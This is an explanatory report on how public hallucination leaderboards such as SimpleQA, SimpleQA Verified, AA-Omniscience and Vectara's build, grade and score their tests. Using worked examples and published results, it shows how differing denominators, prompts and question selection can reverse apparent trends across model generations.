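# Reading hallucination trends across AI model generations from public leaderboards

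## What hallucination leaderboards measure

A hallucination leaderboard publicly ranks language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by how often they present false or unsupported statements as fact. A company or research group gives many models the same tasks, grades their replies and publishes the results, usually adding new models as they are released. Because the rankings cover successive releases, people also cite them as evidence that newer models hallucinate more or less often than older ones.

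Leaderboards can rank the same model very differently within weeks of its release. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) that Google's new model ranked first on its main measure of knowledge and hallucination. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, noted when launching a new version of its own leaderboard that the "just-released" Gemini 3 Pro had not made the top 25. The two companies tested different tasks. Artificial Analysis asked the model difficult questions that it had to answer from memory, while Vectara gave it articles to summarize. Artificial Analysis also found that Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated more than other models when it lacked the right answer, but the model still ranked first because it answered many more questions correctly.

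### Hallucination, fabrication and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model replying that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse. Fabrication is a type of hallucination in which the model invents details about something that it does not know or that does not exist. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three made up an expansion, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which presents a widely used test of short factual questions, includes the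 sample reply "I don't know the answer to that question".

Researchers disagree on what counts as hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) treats it as plausible falsehood, and mentions another common definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) argues for a definition close to the second. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, its answer is false after the 2024 Paris games but consistent with its training data. *HalluLens* therefore calls the answer a factuality failure rather than a hallucination. A test with an up-to-date answer key would still mark it wrong.

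The source of truth matters as much as the date. Suppose a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general questions might not. They propose that anyone reporting a hallucination rate should specify what counts as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict, which few headlines about falling hallucination rates do.

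### The five steps behind a score

All of these leaderboards follow the same procedure. Someone assembles a question set, writes a prompt, runs a model at particular settings, has a grader mark the replies, and uses a formula to turn the marks into a score. A different choice at any of these five steps can change the score even when the model is the same.

The choice of questions determines how hard a test is, and it can make the test harder for some models than for others. OpenAI hired people to write the SimpleQA questions and required that most of the questions cause GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to hallucinate, which disadvantaged those two models more than later models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis has an AI agent write questions from authoritative sources and tests them on models from many laboratories. In October 2026 the company removed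 questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to "the dataset change, not model regression". Similarly, hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard rose when that company switched to longer and harder articles. Such changes are version breaks, so scores from before and after them do not belong on the same trend line.

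Scores also depend on the prompt, the instruction that accompanies each question, most of all when it bears on guessing. Jackson and colleagues tell every model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, whereas the standard SimpleQA question carries no such advice. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to compare OpenAI's o4-mini, which answers almost everything, with its GPT-5-mini, which often abstains. On the plain questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate. When the prompt stated how the answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini was more accurate on the same questions.

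It is less clear whether rewording a prompt matters. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts on eight benchmarks, partly with automatic paraphrases, and found unstable results across many model families. However, its method relied on the probabilities that models assign to text, whereas most leaderboards grade written replies. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects their results, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that it tried several prompts and sampling settings on a multiple-choice science test and found no statistically significant difference. That test has only 198 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. An instruction about whether to guess changes a prompt much more than a paraphrase does, and it is the difference to look for when comparing leaderboards.

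A single model can also have several scores, because many models run at more than one level of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis lists some models more than once for that reason. Answers also vary by chance. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. This variation mostly evens out over thousands of questions, and Jackson and colleagues found that repeated runs of their test barely changed the result.

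Technical faults do not even out as readily. Testers often reach openly available models through outside hosting companies, and Epoch AI, testing on other kinds of task, found that some hosts cut replies short or returned nothing. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so all three levels performed alike. Hosts also served a newly released model noticeably worse than an established one. If a leaderboard's makers rush to test each release, they may record hosting bugs as defects of the new generation.

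Most leaderboards use another model for the fourth step, grading. SimpleQA's grader compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one of OpenAI's examples, the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is marked incorrect, because even a hedged contradiction counts as an error. AA-Omniscience's grader treats hedged replies more leniently. Jackson and colleagues give it the example of a reply that says the model doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them right, and they class this reply as not attempted. SimpleQA's rule might well have made it an error.

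Vectara grades summaries with a detector, a smaller model trained to judge whether a text supports a summary. The detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara has changed the detector before, and its *HHEM 2.1* announced an improved version together with a new leaderboard that ran on it. It has since built a second leaderboard that uses a general language model as the grader, guided by examples that people annotated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gives the limitations of existing detectors as the reason. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can have a sizable effect on a score, and names SimpleQA among the tests that depend on a grading model.

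The last step is choosing a formula, mainly deciding how to score abstentions. Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that most count abstentions as wrong answers, so guessing can only help a model's score. Vectara excludes refusals from its hallucination rate and separately publishes the answer rate, the share of prompts the model attempts. AA-Omniscience's main measure subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. Three leaderboards could therefore report quite different figures for the same replies, and a hallucination rate is of little use unless readers know which replies are in its denominator.

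### What each kind of question can detect

Closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory without documents or search, reveal false recall and bad guesses. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both use this format and include only questions with a single correct answer. This makes grading easy, but the number of wrong answers depends on both how many facts a model knows and how often it abstains. The format is also narrow, and OpenAI, which made SimpleQA, calls it an open question whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long replies full of facts.

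Summarization tests instead check a summary against the text that the user supplied. Liu and colleagues illustrate the typical failure with a summary in which a company exceeded analysts' revenue expectations, although the article reported that it had missed them. These tests catch contradictions and unsupported additions, but they don't measure whether anything is true outside the document. Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge, so a true fact that the model adds from memory counts as an error in its test, and a faithful summary of a false article passes.

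Questions about invented things are the most direct test of fabrication. Bang and colleagues asked models about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a brand of printer called JetPrintIMIO. None of them exists, so there are no facts about them for a model to have learned, and any specific description counts as a hallucination. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on such a test, so Bang and colleagues also asked the same models about real things and counted the needless refusals.

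A model that does well on one of these tasks may not do well on another. *HalluScore* (2026) counts several types of error separately. All the models it tested made factual errors far more often than faithfulness errors, which are departures from the material or instructions they were given. Questions based on a false premise, which are similar to questions about invented things, misled every model.

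Most public leaderboards contain no questions about invented things. Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has a real answer, and every summary in Vectara's leaderboard is based on a real article. A model could improve on all three without being tested on questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up bookstore.

### Three meanings of a generational trend

People who say that hallucination is falling, or rising, "with each generation" may have any of three comparisons in mind.

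One kind of trend is the best score on a leaderboard over time. Epoch AI collects benchmark results partly to track the state of the art, and Artificial Analysis plots scores against release dates. The best score shows what is possible at a given date, but on a fixed test it can only improve or stay level, even if most new models are getting worse. The leading model may also come from a different company each time. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was the first leader on AA-Omniscience, as Jackson and colleagues reported, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro then displaced it. By November 2026, three models each led a different column of AA-Omniscience v1.1: Gemini 4 Carbon had the best main score, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate.

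Another is the average of new releases. It can rise or fall, but it depends on which models come out and which of them the leaderboard's makers test. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to know more but do not consistently hallucinate less. Many small, cheap releases could therefore lower average accuracy even while every company's best model improved. A model listed at four settings counts four times unless someone corrects for it. Old models also drop out. Vectara did not carry over to its new leaderboard the models it believed were no longer widely used.

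The third comparison is between successive models in one family. The Decoder's news report *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* notes a large drop in hallucination rate from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the three comparisons, this one is the most relevant to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, and it gives the best evidence on whether newer models behave differently, provided that both were tested on the same version of the benchmark. But models in the same family can still differ in many ways, such as their size or how long they reason before replying. The comparison is easiest to check when the company keeps snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model that a tester can run again later.

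Whichever comparison one chooses, several confounds can create a trend or hide one:

- A newer model may attempt more questions than its predecessor: in Bang and colleagues' closed-book test, Llama 3.3 70B refused less than the same-sized Llama 3.1, gave more correct answers, and was wrong in a larger share of its attempts.
- A new prompt can encourage or discourage guessing in every model tested after the change.
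- A harder question set can make a whole generation look worse than the one before it.
- A new grader may pass replies that the old one would have failed, or the reverse.
- Test questions, or discussion of them, can leak into the training data of later models, which is why Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of theirs.
- A chatbot with web search can look up what an older model, tested without search, had to remember.

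## How the choice of rate can reverse a trend

Two people can correctly report opposite trends in hallucination from the same test results if one divides the number of wrong answers by all the questions and the other divides it by only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. If a new model answers more questions correctly than its predecessor but abstains on a smaller share of the rest, it can give fewer wrong answers overall and still have a higher "hallucination rate" by the second measure.

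### Seven measures of the same replies

A closed-book test sorts replies into up to four groups: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). These add up to N, the number of questions. The partly correct group is for replies at the wrong level of detail. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, the reference answer for the heating value of coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and a model replies "25". SimpleQA has no such grade, so p is zero there.

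In this invented example, three models take a test with 1,000 questions. The old model answers 300 correctly and 500 incorrectly, and abstains on 200. A bold new model answers 600 correctly and 340 incorrectly, and abstains on 60. A cautious new model answers 500 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and abstains on 400. No answers are partly correct.

| Measure | Formula | Old | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
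| Answer rate | (c + p + i) / N | 80% | 94% | 60% |
| Accuracy | c / N | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong-answer share | i / N | 50% | 34% | 10% |
| Error rate among attempts | i / (c + p + i) | 62.5% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| AA hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 71.4% | 85.0% | 20.0% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | −20 | 26 | 40 |
| F-score | 2c / (N + c + p + i) | 33.3% | 61.9% | 62.5% |

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, defines the F-score as the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F-score by answering only the few questions it is sure of. In the paper's example, a model that is right in 80% of its attempts but answers only 19% of all questions correctly has an F-score of about 30%.

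The bold model gave wrong answers to 34% of questions, a third fewer than the old model's 50%, but its AA hallucination rate was higher, at 85% compared with 71%. The company that made them could therefore accurately report an improvement, and a critic could accurately report the opposite. The answer rate is neither good nor bad in itself. Of the other six measures, only the AA hallucination rate favors the old model over the bold one. The cautious model does better than the old one on all six. Between the two new models, the bold one does better on accuracy and the cautious one on the other five, although their F-scores are nearly equal.

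Of these measures, the wrong-answer share is the closest to what a user would experience, if the user's questions resemble the test's. The AA hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that Google's model had scored 91% on this measure, but warned that this did not mean 91% of the model's answers were false. If a model with that rate answered half of the questions correctly, 45.5% of its replies would be wrong.

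Other benchmarks also differ in their denominators. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, also calculates its hallucination rate among failures only. Vectara's summary hallucination rate leaves out refusals, which makes it more like an error rate among attempts. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines how often models refer to nonexistent software packages when writing code, and it reports two rates. The first is the share of all package references that are hallucinated, which excludes refusals. The second is the share of all replies that contain at least one hallucinated reference, so every refusal lowers it. The models refused between 1% and 32% of requests. If two models with those refusal rates each included a nonexistent package in 10% of the programs they wrote, their rates across all replies would be 9.9% and 6.8%, and the model that refused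 more would look safer.

Reversals also happen between real generations. On the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had higher accuracy than the newer GPT-5, but a larger share of GPT-5's attempts were correct (64.3% against 58.2%), and it had the higher F-score. Dividing accuracy by the share of attempts that were correct shows that o3 attempted about 98% of the questions and GPT-5 less than 89%. Looking only at accuracy would suggest that OpenAI's models had become slightly worse at recalling facts, when much of the difference could come from GPT-5 guessing less often.

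### Separating knowledge from abstention

Two identities connect these measures. The first is:

**Wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × AA hallucination rate**

It follows from the definitions. The share of questions that a model does not answer correctly is (p + i + a) / N. Multiplying this by i / (p + i + a) leaves i / N. In other words, a wrong answer requires two things to happen: the model lacks the right answer, and it then gives a wrong one instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. The second identity is simpler, because (c − i) / N is just c / N minus i / N:

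**Net score = accuracy − wrong-answer share** (in percentage points)

The first identity lets readers estimate how much of an improvement comes from knowing more and how much from abstaining more. Suppose the old model's accuracy rose to the bold model's 60% while its AA hallucination rate stayed at 71.4%. Its wrong-answer share would be 40% × 71.4%, or 28.6%, compared with the bold model's actual 34%. Higher accuracy therefore lowered the wrong-answer share by 21.4 percentage points, and the higher AA rate raised it by 5.4. By the same calculation, higher accuracy lowered the cautious model's share by 14.3 points, and the lower AA rate lowered it by another 25.7.

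These sizes depend on the order of the steps. Changing the AA rate first would give a reduction of 25.5 points and an increase of 9.5 for the bold model, and reductions of 4 and 36 for the cautious one. The directions are the same in either order, so they are safer to rely on than the exact split.

The identities can also be used to calculate numbers that a leaderboard's headline omits. Claude Fable 5.1, the accuracy leader on AA-Omniscience v1.1 in November 2026, answered 68% of the questions correctly, but Artificial Analysis ranked it only third on net score, with 46. The difference between 68 and 46 is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 22%. Its AA hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, because it answered 22% of the questions wrongly out of the 32% it did not get right.

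However, lucky guesses raise accuracy, so it is not a pure measure of knowledge. The two models in the invented example might have learned exactly the same facts. The cautious model abstained on 400 questions, and if it had guessed at all of them and got a quarter right, its accuracy would have matched the bold model's 60%.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in a real model. It describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow a target in the prompt for how accurate its attempted answers should be, then testing it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and the share of its attempts that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. Multiplying these averages gives rough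 values for the other measures. Accuracy fell from about 55% to 41%, the wrong-answer share from 26% to 10%, and the AA hallucination rate from 58% to 17%. The trained model and its stored knowledge were the same throughout, but if these had been two releases from one company, a reader could easily have thought the second model knew much less.

He and colleagues also measured what they call forced accuracy, or accuracy when the model may not abstain. This measure is better for comparing two models' knowledge, although it still includes lucky guesses. A leaderboard that tested every model both with and without the option to abstain would make it much easier to distinguish gains in knowledge from increased guessing.

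### What a wrong answer should cost

Net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but nothing about the test requires that number. Wei and colleagues describe the general version, in which a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs some penalty, here called k:

**Score = 100 × (c − k × i) / N**

With k = 0 this score is accuracy, and with k = 1 it is net score. The bold model scores 60 − 34k and the cautious one 50 − 10k, so they tie when k is about 0.42. The bold model is better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does less than 0.42 times as much harm as a correct one does good, and the cautious model is better for anyone who thinks it does more. The old model, at 30 − 50k, scores lower than both at any penalty.

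The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If its chance of being right is q, answering earns q − k(1 − q) points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Answering therefore pays when q is greater than k / (1 + k). Calling that threshold t and rearranging gives:

**k = t / (1 − t)**

| Penalty k | Answering pays above t | Old | Bold | Cautious | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
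| 0 | 0% | 30 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 29% | 9 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 43 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −20 | 26 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −120 | −42 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −420 | −246 | −40 | 0 |

(*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The 29% threshold in the second row is the success rate on the bold model's extra attempts, since it attempts 340 more questions than the cautious one and gets 100 more right. The choice between the models depends on whether extra attempts with that success rate are worth having, which may be true for a pub quiz but is unlikely for questions about drug doses.

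Kalai and colleagues argue that testers should put the threshold in the prompt, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have similarly penalized wrong answers and explained the scoring in their instructions. If the prompt doesn't state the threshold, no single model will generally be best at every penalty, because a model that suits a low penalty will guess too much under a high one. Stating it could let one model adapt and come first at every setting. AA-Omniscience's prompt encourages abstention but doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer.

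Stating a threshold helps only if models can estimate their own chances of being right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that they consistently overstated it. Even after special training, the Qwen model in the experiment by He and colleagues missed the requested accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points on a set of SimpleQA questions, although it usually met the target on easier benchmarks. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves the model fewer answerable questions to pick out.

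The F-score also has a threshold. Wei and colleagues show that guessing always raises the expected F-score if the model is more than 50% sure, and they count this as a flaw. The exact threshold is lower, at half of the model's current F-score. On a test without partly correct answers, the F-score is 2c / (2c + 2i + a). Attempting a question instead of abstaining adds 1 to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. If the chance of being right is q, the score therefore rises on average when 2q is greater than F. For the two new models this threshold is about 31%, slightly above the 29% success rate of the bold model's extra attempts, which is why their F-scores are so close, with the cautious model just ahead. The F-score encourages guessing most in the weakest models. A model with an F-score of 10%, for example, would gain on average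 from any guess with more than a 5% chance of being right.

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero at any penalty, as the last column of the table shows, because it would give no correct or wrong answers. On net score it would beat the old model, even though the old model can answer 300 questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a program would have come fourth among the 36 models they first tested, though all of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would raise a model that answers everything and is right half the time from 0 to 25 points and leave the program at zero.

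On the other measures in the first table, this program's accuracy and F-score are zero, the worst possible, while its AA hallucination rate is zero, the best possible, and its error rate among attempts is undefined because it made none. These differences matter when a company combines several measures. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking of models gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, and does not use net score. The program would get 5 of those 15 points without answering a question. The old model would get 4.4, the bold one 6.8 and the cautious one 9.

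### Why the remaining unknown questions get harder

The bold model's higher AA hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that it bluffs more than the old model, because the two rates cover different sets of questions. The old model's rate covers the 700 questions that it failed to answer correctly, and the bold model's covers only 400. The smaller set is probably harder, because a model usually learns well-documented facts before obscure ones.

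Suppose the bold model knows everything the old one knew, plus the answers to 300 more questions, and that the old model answered 160 of those 300 wrongly and abstained on the other 140. Removing them from the old model's 500 wrong answers and 200 abstentions leaves 340 wrong answers and 60 abstentions, exactly the bold model's record. In that case, the bold model treats every question it still can't answer just as the old one did. Its AA hallucination rate rose from 71% to 85% only because it learned the answers to many questions on which the old model abstained.

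A different set of 300 questions would have produced a different rate. If the old model had answered all 300 wrongly, 200 wrong answers and 200 abstentions would remain, and the rate would fall to 50%. If the 300 had included all 200 of the old model's abstentions, only wrong answers would remain, and the rate would be 100%. The same gain in accuracy could therefore produce any rate from 50% to 100%, with no change in how the model handles the questions it doesn't know.

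On a real test, it is hard to predict whether this effect will raise or lower the rate. If a model more easily recognizes that it doesn't know about a very obscure topic, the rate would fall as the easier questions drop out. But the rate would rise if the hardest questions are those with a tempting wrong answer, such as a famous person who shares a name with an obscure one. Jackson and colleagues caution that their grouping of models into more and less reliable may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

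The best check is to take the questions that neither model answered correctly and see whether the newer model abstained on more of them. This holds the questions constant, although the result applies only to questions too hard for both models. It requires the individual replies, which a leaderboard does not show, but an outsider could produce them by running both models on the public portion of AA-Omniscience. Scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated across 86 models when Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1.

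One advantage of the AA hallucination rate over the other measures is that it stays the same if a leaderboard removes questions that every model answers correctly, because its denominator excludes correct answers. Removing 200 such questions from the invented test would cut the bold model's accuracy from 60% to 50% and its net score from 26 to 7.5, but its AA hallucination rate would still be 85%.

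Questions about things that do not exist largely avoid the selection problem, because the set of questions a model cannot answer does not shrink with each generation. No description of such a thing can be correct, so the wrong-answer share also equals the AA hallucination rate.

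## Short factual questions answered from memory

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in October 2024, quickly became the standard closed-book test. Less than a year later, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presented Google's shorter, cleaner version. Together, the tests cover models from Claude 3 and GPT-4o to those of 2026. However, their makers chose questions that particular models had got wrong, which puts those models at a disadvantage compared with later ones.

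### How OpenAI wrote and checked the questions

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

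To estimate how many errors remained, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and 94.4% of those answers matched the answer key. Half of the 56 mismatches were mistakes by the grader or the third trainer, and the other half were real faults in the questions. One faulty question was about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which happened in both 2014 and 2015. About 3% of the test is therefore unreliable, which hardly matters when models score 40% but would matter a lot if they approached 97%. Wei and colleagues also checked the grader by reading 300 graded replies, and they disagreed with only two of the grades.

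### Selection against GPT-4

While writing a question, each trainer also saw replies from four OpenAI models and graded them. The trainer had to replace any question that none of the four answered incorrectly, including one on which all four abstained, because abstentions did not count as errors. For most of the project all four models were versions of GPT-4, so this rule favored questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly instead of abstaining. Toward the end, OpenAI replaced one of the four with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.

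The rule distorts comparisons between models. Suppose four models, and a fifth that the trainers never see, can each answer 60% of the trainers' draft questions. If the models' errors are independent, all four are right on 13% of the drafts, which the trainers throw away. On the remaining questions, each of the four scores 54%, while the fifth still scores 60%. If the four models instead always fail on the same questions, the trainers keep only those questions, and the four score zero while the fifth still scores 60%. Versions of GPT-4 probably share many errors but not all of them, so the real handicap is between these extremes.

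A later model that knew exactly as much as GPT-4 but had different gaps would therefore look like an improvement. This advantage is smaller for a model trained on data similar to GPT-4's, because it will share some of the same gaps.

Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check that the questions were not hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the questions were hard for other models too. But this check doesn't measure how much the selection of questions handicapped GPT-4o, because nobody knows how the two models would have compared on unselected questions.

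The models in that first test also differed greatly in how often they guessed. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini each answered a little over 8% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o-mini abstained on only 1% and o1-mini on 28.5%, so their wrong-answer shares were 90.5% and 63.4%. OpenAI suggested that o1-mini, which reasons before it replies, may use that reasoning to recognize what it doesn't know. Between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 28.9%, because the newer model knew more or guessed better. Abstentions fell from 39.6% to 35%, and the wrong-answer share stayed at 36% to 37%.

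### What Google changed in SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for instance. They kept only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and dropped 809 questions because the source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages. They then balanced the topics and types of answer, which cut the share of questions about dates from 33% to 22%. After they corrected or removed questions whose sources conflicted, 1,073 questions were left.

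They also rewrote the grader's instructions. The original grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, so it failed a model that gave 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 when the answer key had 8,282. The new answer key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. (The F-score combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are correct.) The new instructions also require the grader to ignore extra details and to treat a list of possible answers as an abstention unless the model settles on one.

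The cleaning made the test easier, and Haas and colleagues made it harder again with a second round of selection. When choosing which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Finally, they removed another 73 questions that all three models had answered correctly. That left 1,000 questions and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score to 55.6, still the best result at launch in September 2025. The table gives the launch results for nine of the 13 models, with the wrong-answer share calculated from the published accuracy and answer rate.

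| Model | F-score | Change from SimpleQA | Accuracy | Answer rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | +0.5 | 55.3% | 98.9% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | +1.8 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 43.7% |
| o3 | 51.9 | +1.9 | 51.6% | 99.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | −3.5 | 34.4% | 97.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 | −4.0 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2 | −1.4 | 27.8% | 96.9% | 69.1% |
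| GPT-5 mini | 24.6 | +1.1 | 17.3% | 40.4% | 23.1% |
| o4-mini | 23.4 | +2.9 | 23.0% | 96.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.7 | −4.4 | 12.5% | 33.9% | 21.4% |

Only GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly worse on the new test than on the old one. Haas and colleagues had selected questions against GPT-4o and against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of the two Claude models. This pattern would be expected if newer models inherit a handicap from older ones in the same family. It is not conclusive, because the topics and the answer key changed at the same time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points although its predecessor was the third model used for selection.

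Models with similar F-scores can behave very differently. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are almost tied, but Flash gave wrong answers to 69% of the questions and Opus 4 to only 16%. The F-score can also make a newer model look less knowledgeable than its predecessor. On the original 4,326 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0 in OpenAI's test in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 23 in Google's test a year later. Sonnet 4 abstained on two-thirds of the Verified questions, roughly twice the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet left unanswered on the original set, so much of the drop probably came from more frequent abstention.

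Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified has since risen well above the launch results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that the model answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the benchmark launched. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the other 29.8% it answered wrongly.

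Epoch AI publishes the most useful independent series of scores, but a change of prompt interrupts it. Google maintains the official leaderboard, while Epoch AI runs the test itself and reports plain accuracy. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that until August 2026 its researchers gave each model only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Sonnet 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 36%, even if every answer it gave was correct. On August 27, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and retired all the scores it had measured without that instruction. Among the models it retested, the average share of unanswered questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

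The new scores are a much better guide to what models know, and are close to the forced accuracy that He and colleagues measured, but they no longer indicate whether newer models admit ignorance. Epoch AI also warns that Qwen3-Max-Instruct may have seen the questions in training.

Lists of scores reported by developers are harder to use. LLM Stats' *SimpleQA* page ranks 44 models by such scores. The average is 37.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ranks first at 97.1%. Haas and colleagues found that models do almost perfectly on their version of the benchmark once they can use search, so the top score most likely reflects search rather than memory.

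### OpenAI's own figures, from o1 to GPT-6

OpenAI publishes a system card, or safety report, with each major model. In the card for o1, OpenAI (2024) reported results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal test of questions about people based on publicly available facts. Willison (2025), in *21st April 2025*, noted that OpenAI appeared to have shared no further details of PersonQA.

The system cards give an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each test but don't state the denominator of the hallucination rate. For SimpleQA, it is all questions. Kalai and colleagues broke down the result for the small model GPT-5 thinking mini into 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstained, and OpenAI's system card also gives a hallucination rate of 26%. This report calls that rate the wrong-answer share. Subtracting it and the accuracy from 100% gives the share of abstentions. The table assumes that PersonQA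 works the same way. All figures are percentages of all questions.

| System card | Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA abstained | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong | PersonQA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-4o | 38 | 61 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| o1, December 2024 | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
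| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5 main | 46 | 47 | 7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5 thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | – | – | – |
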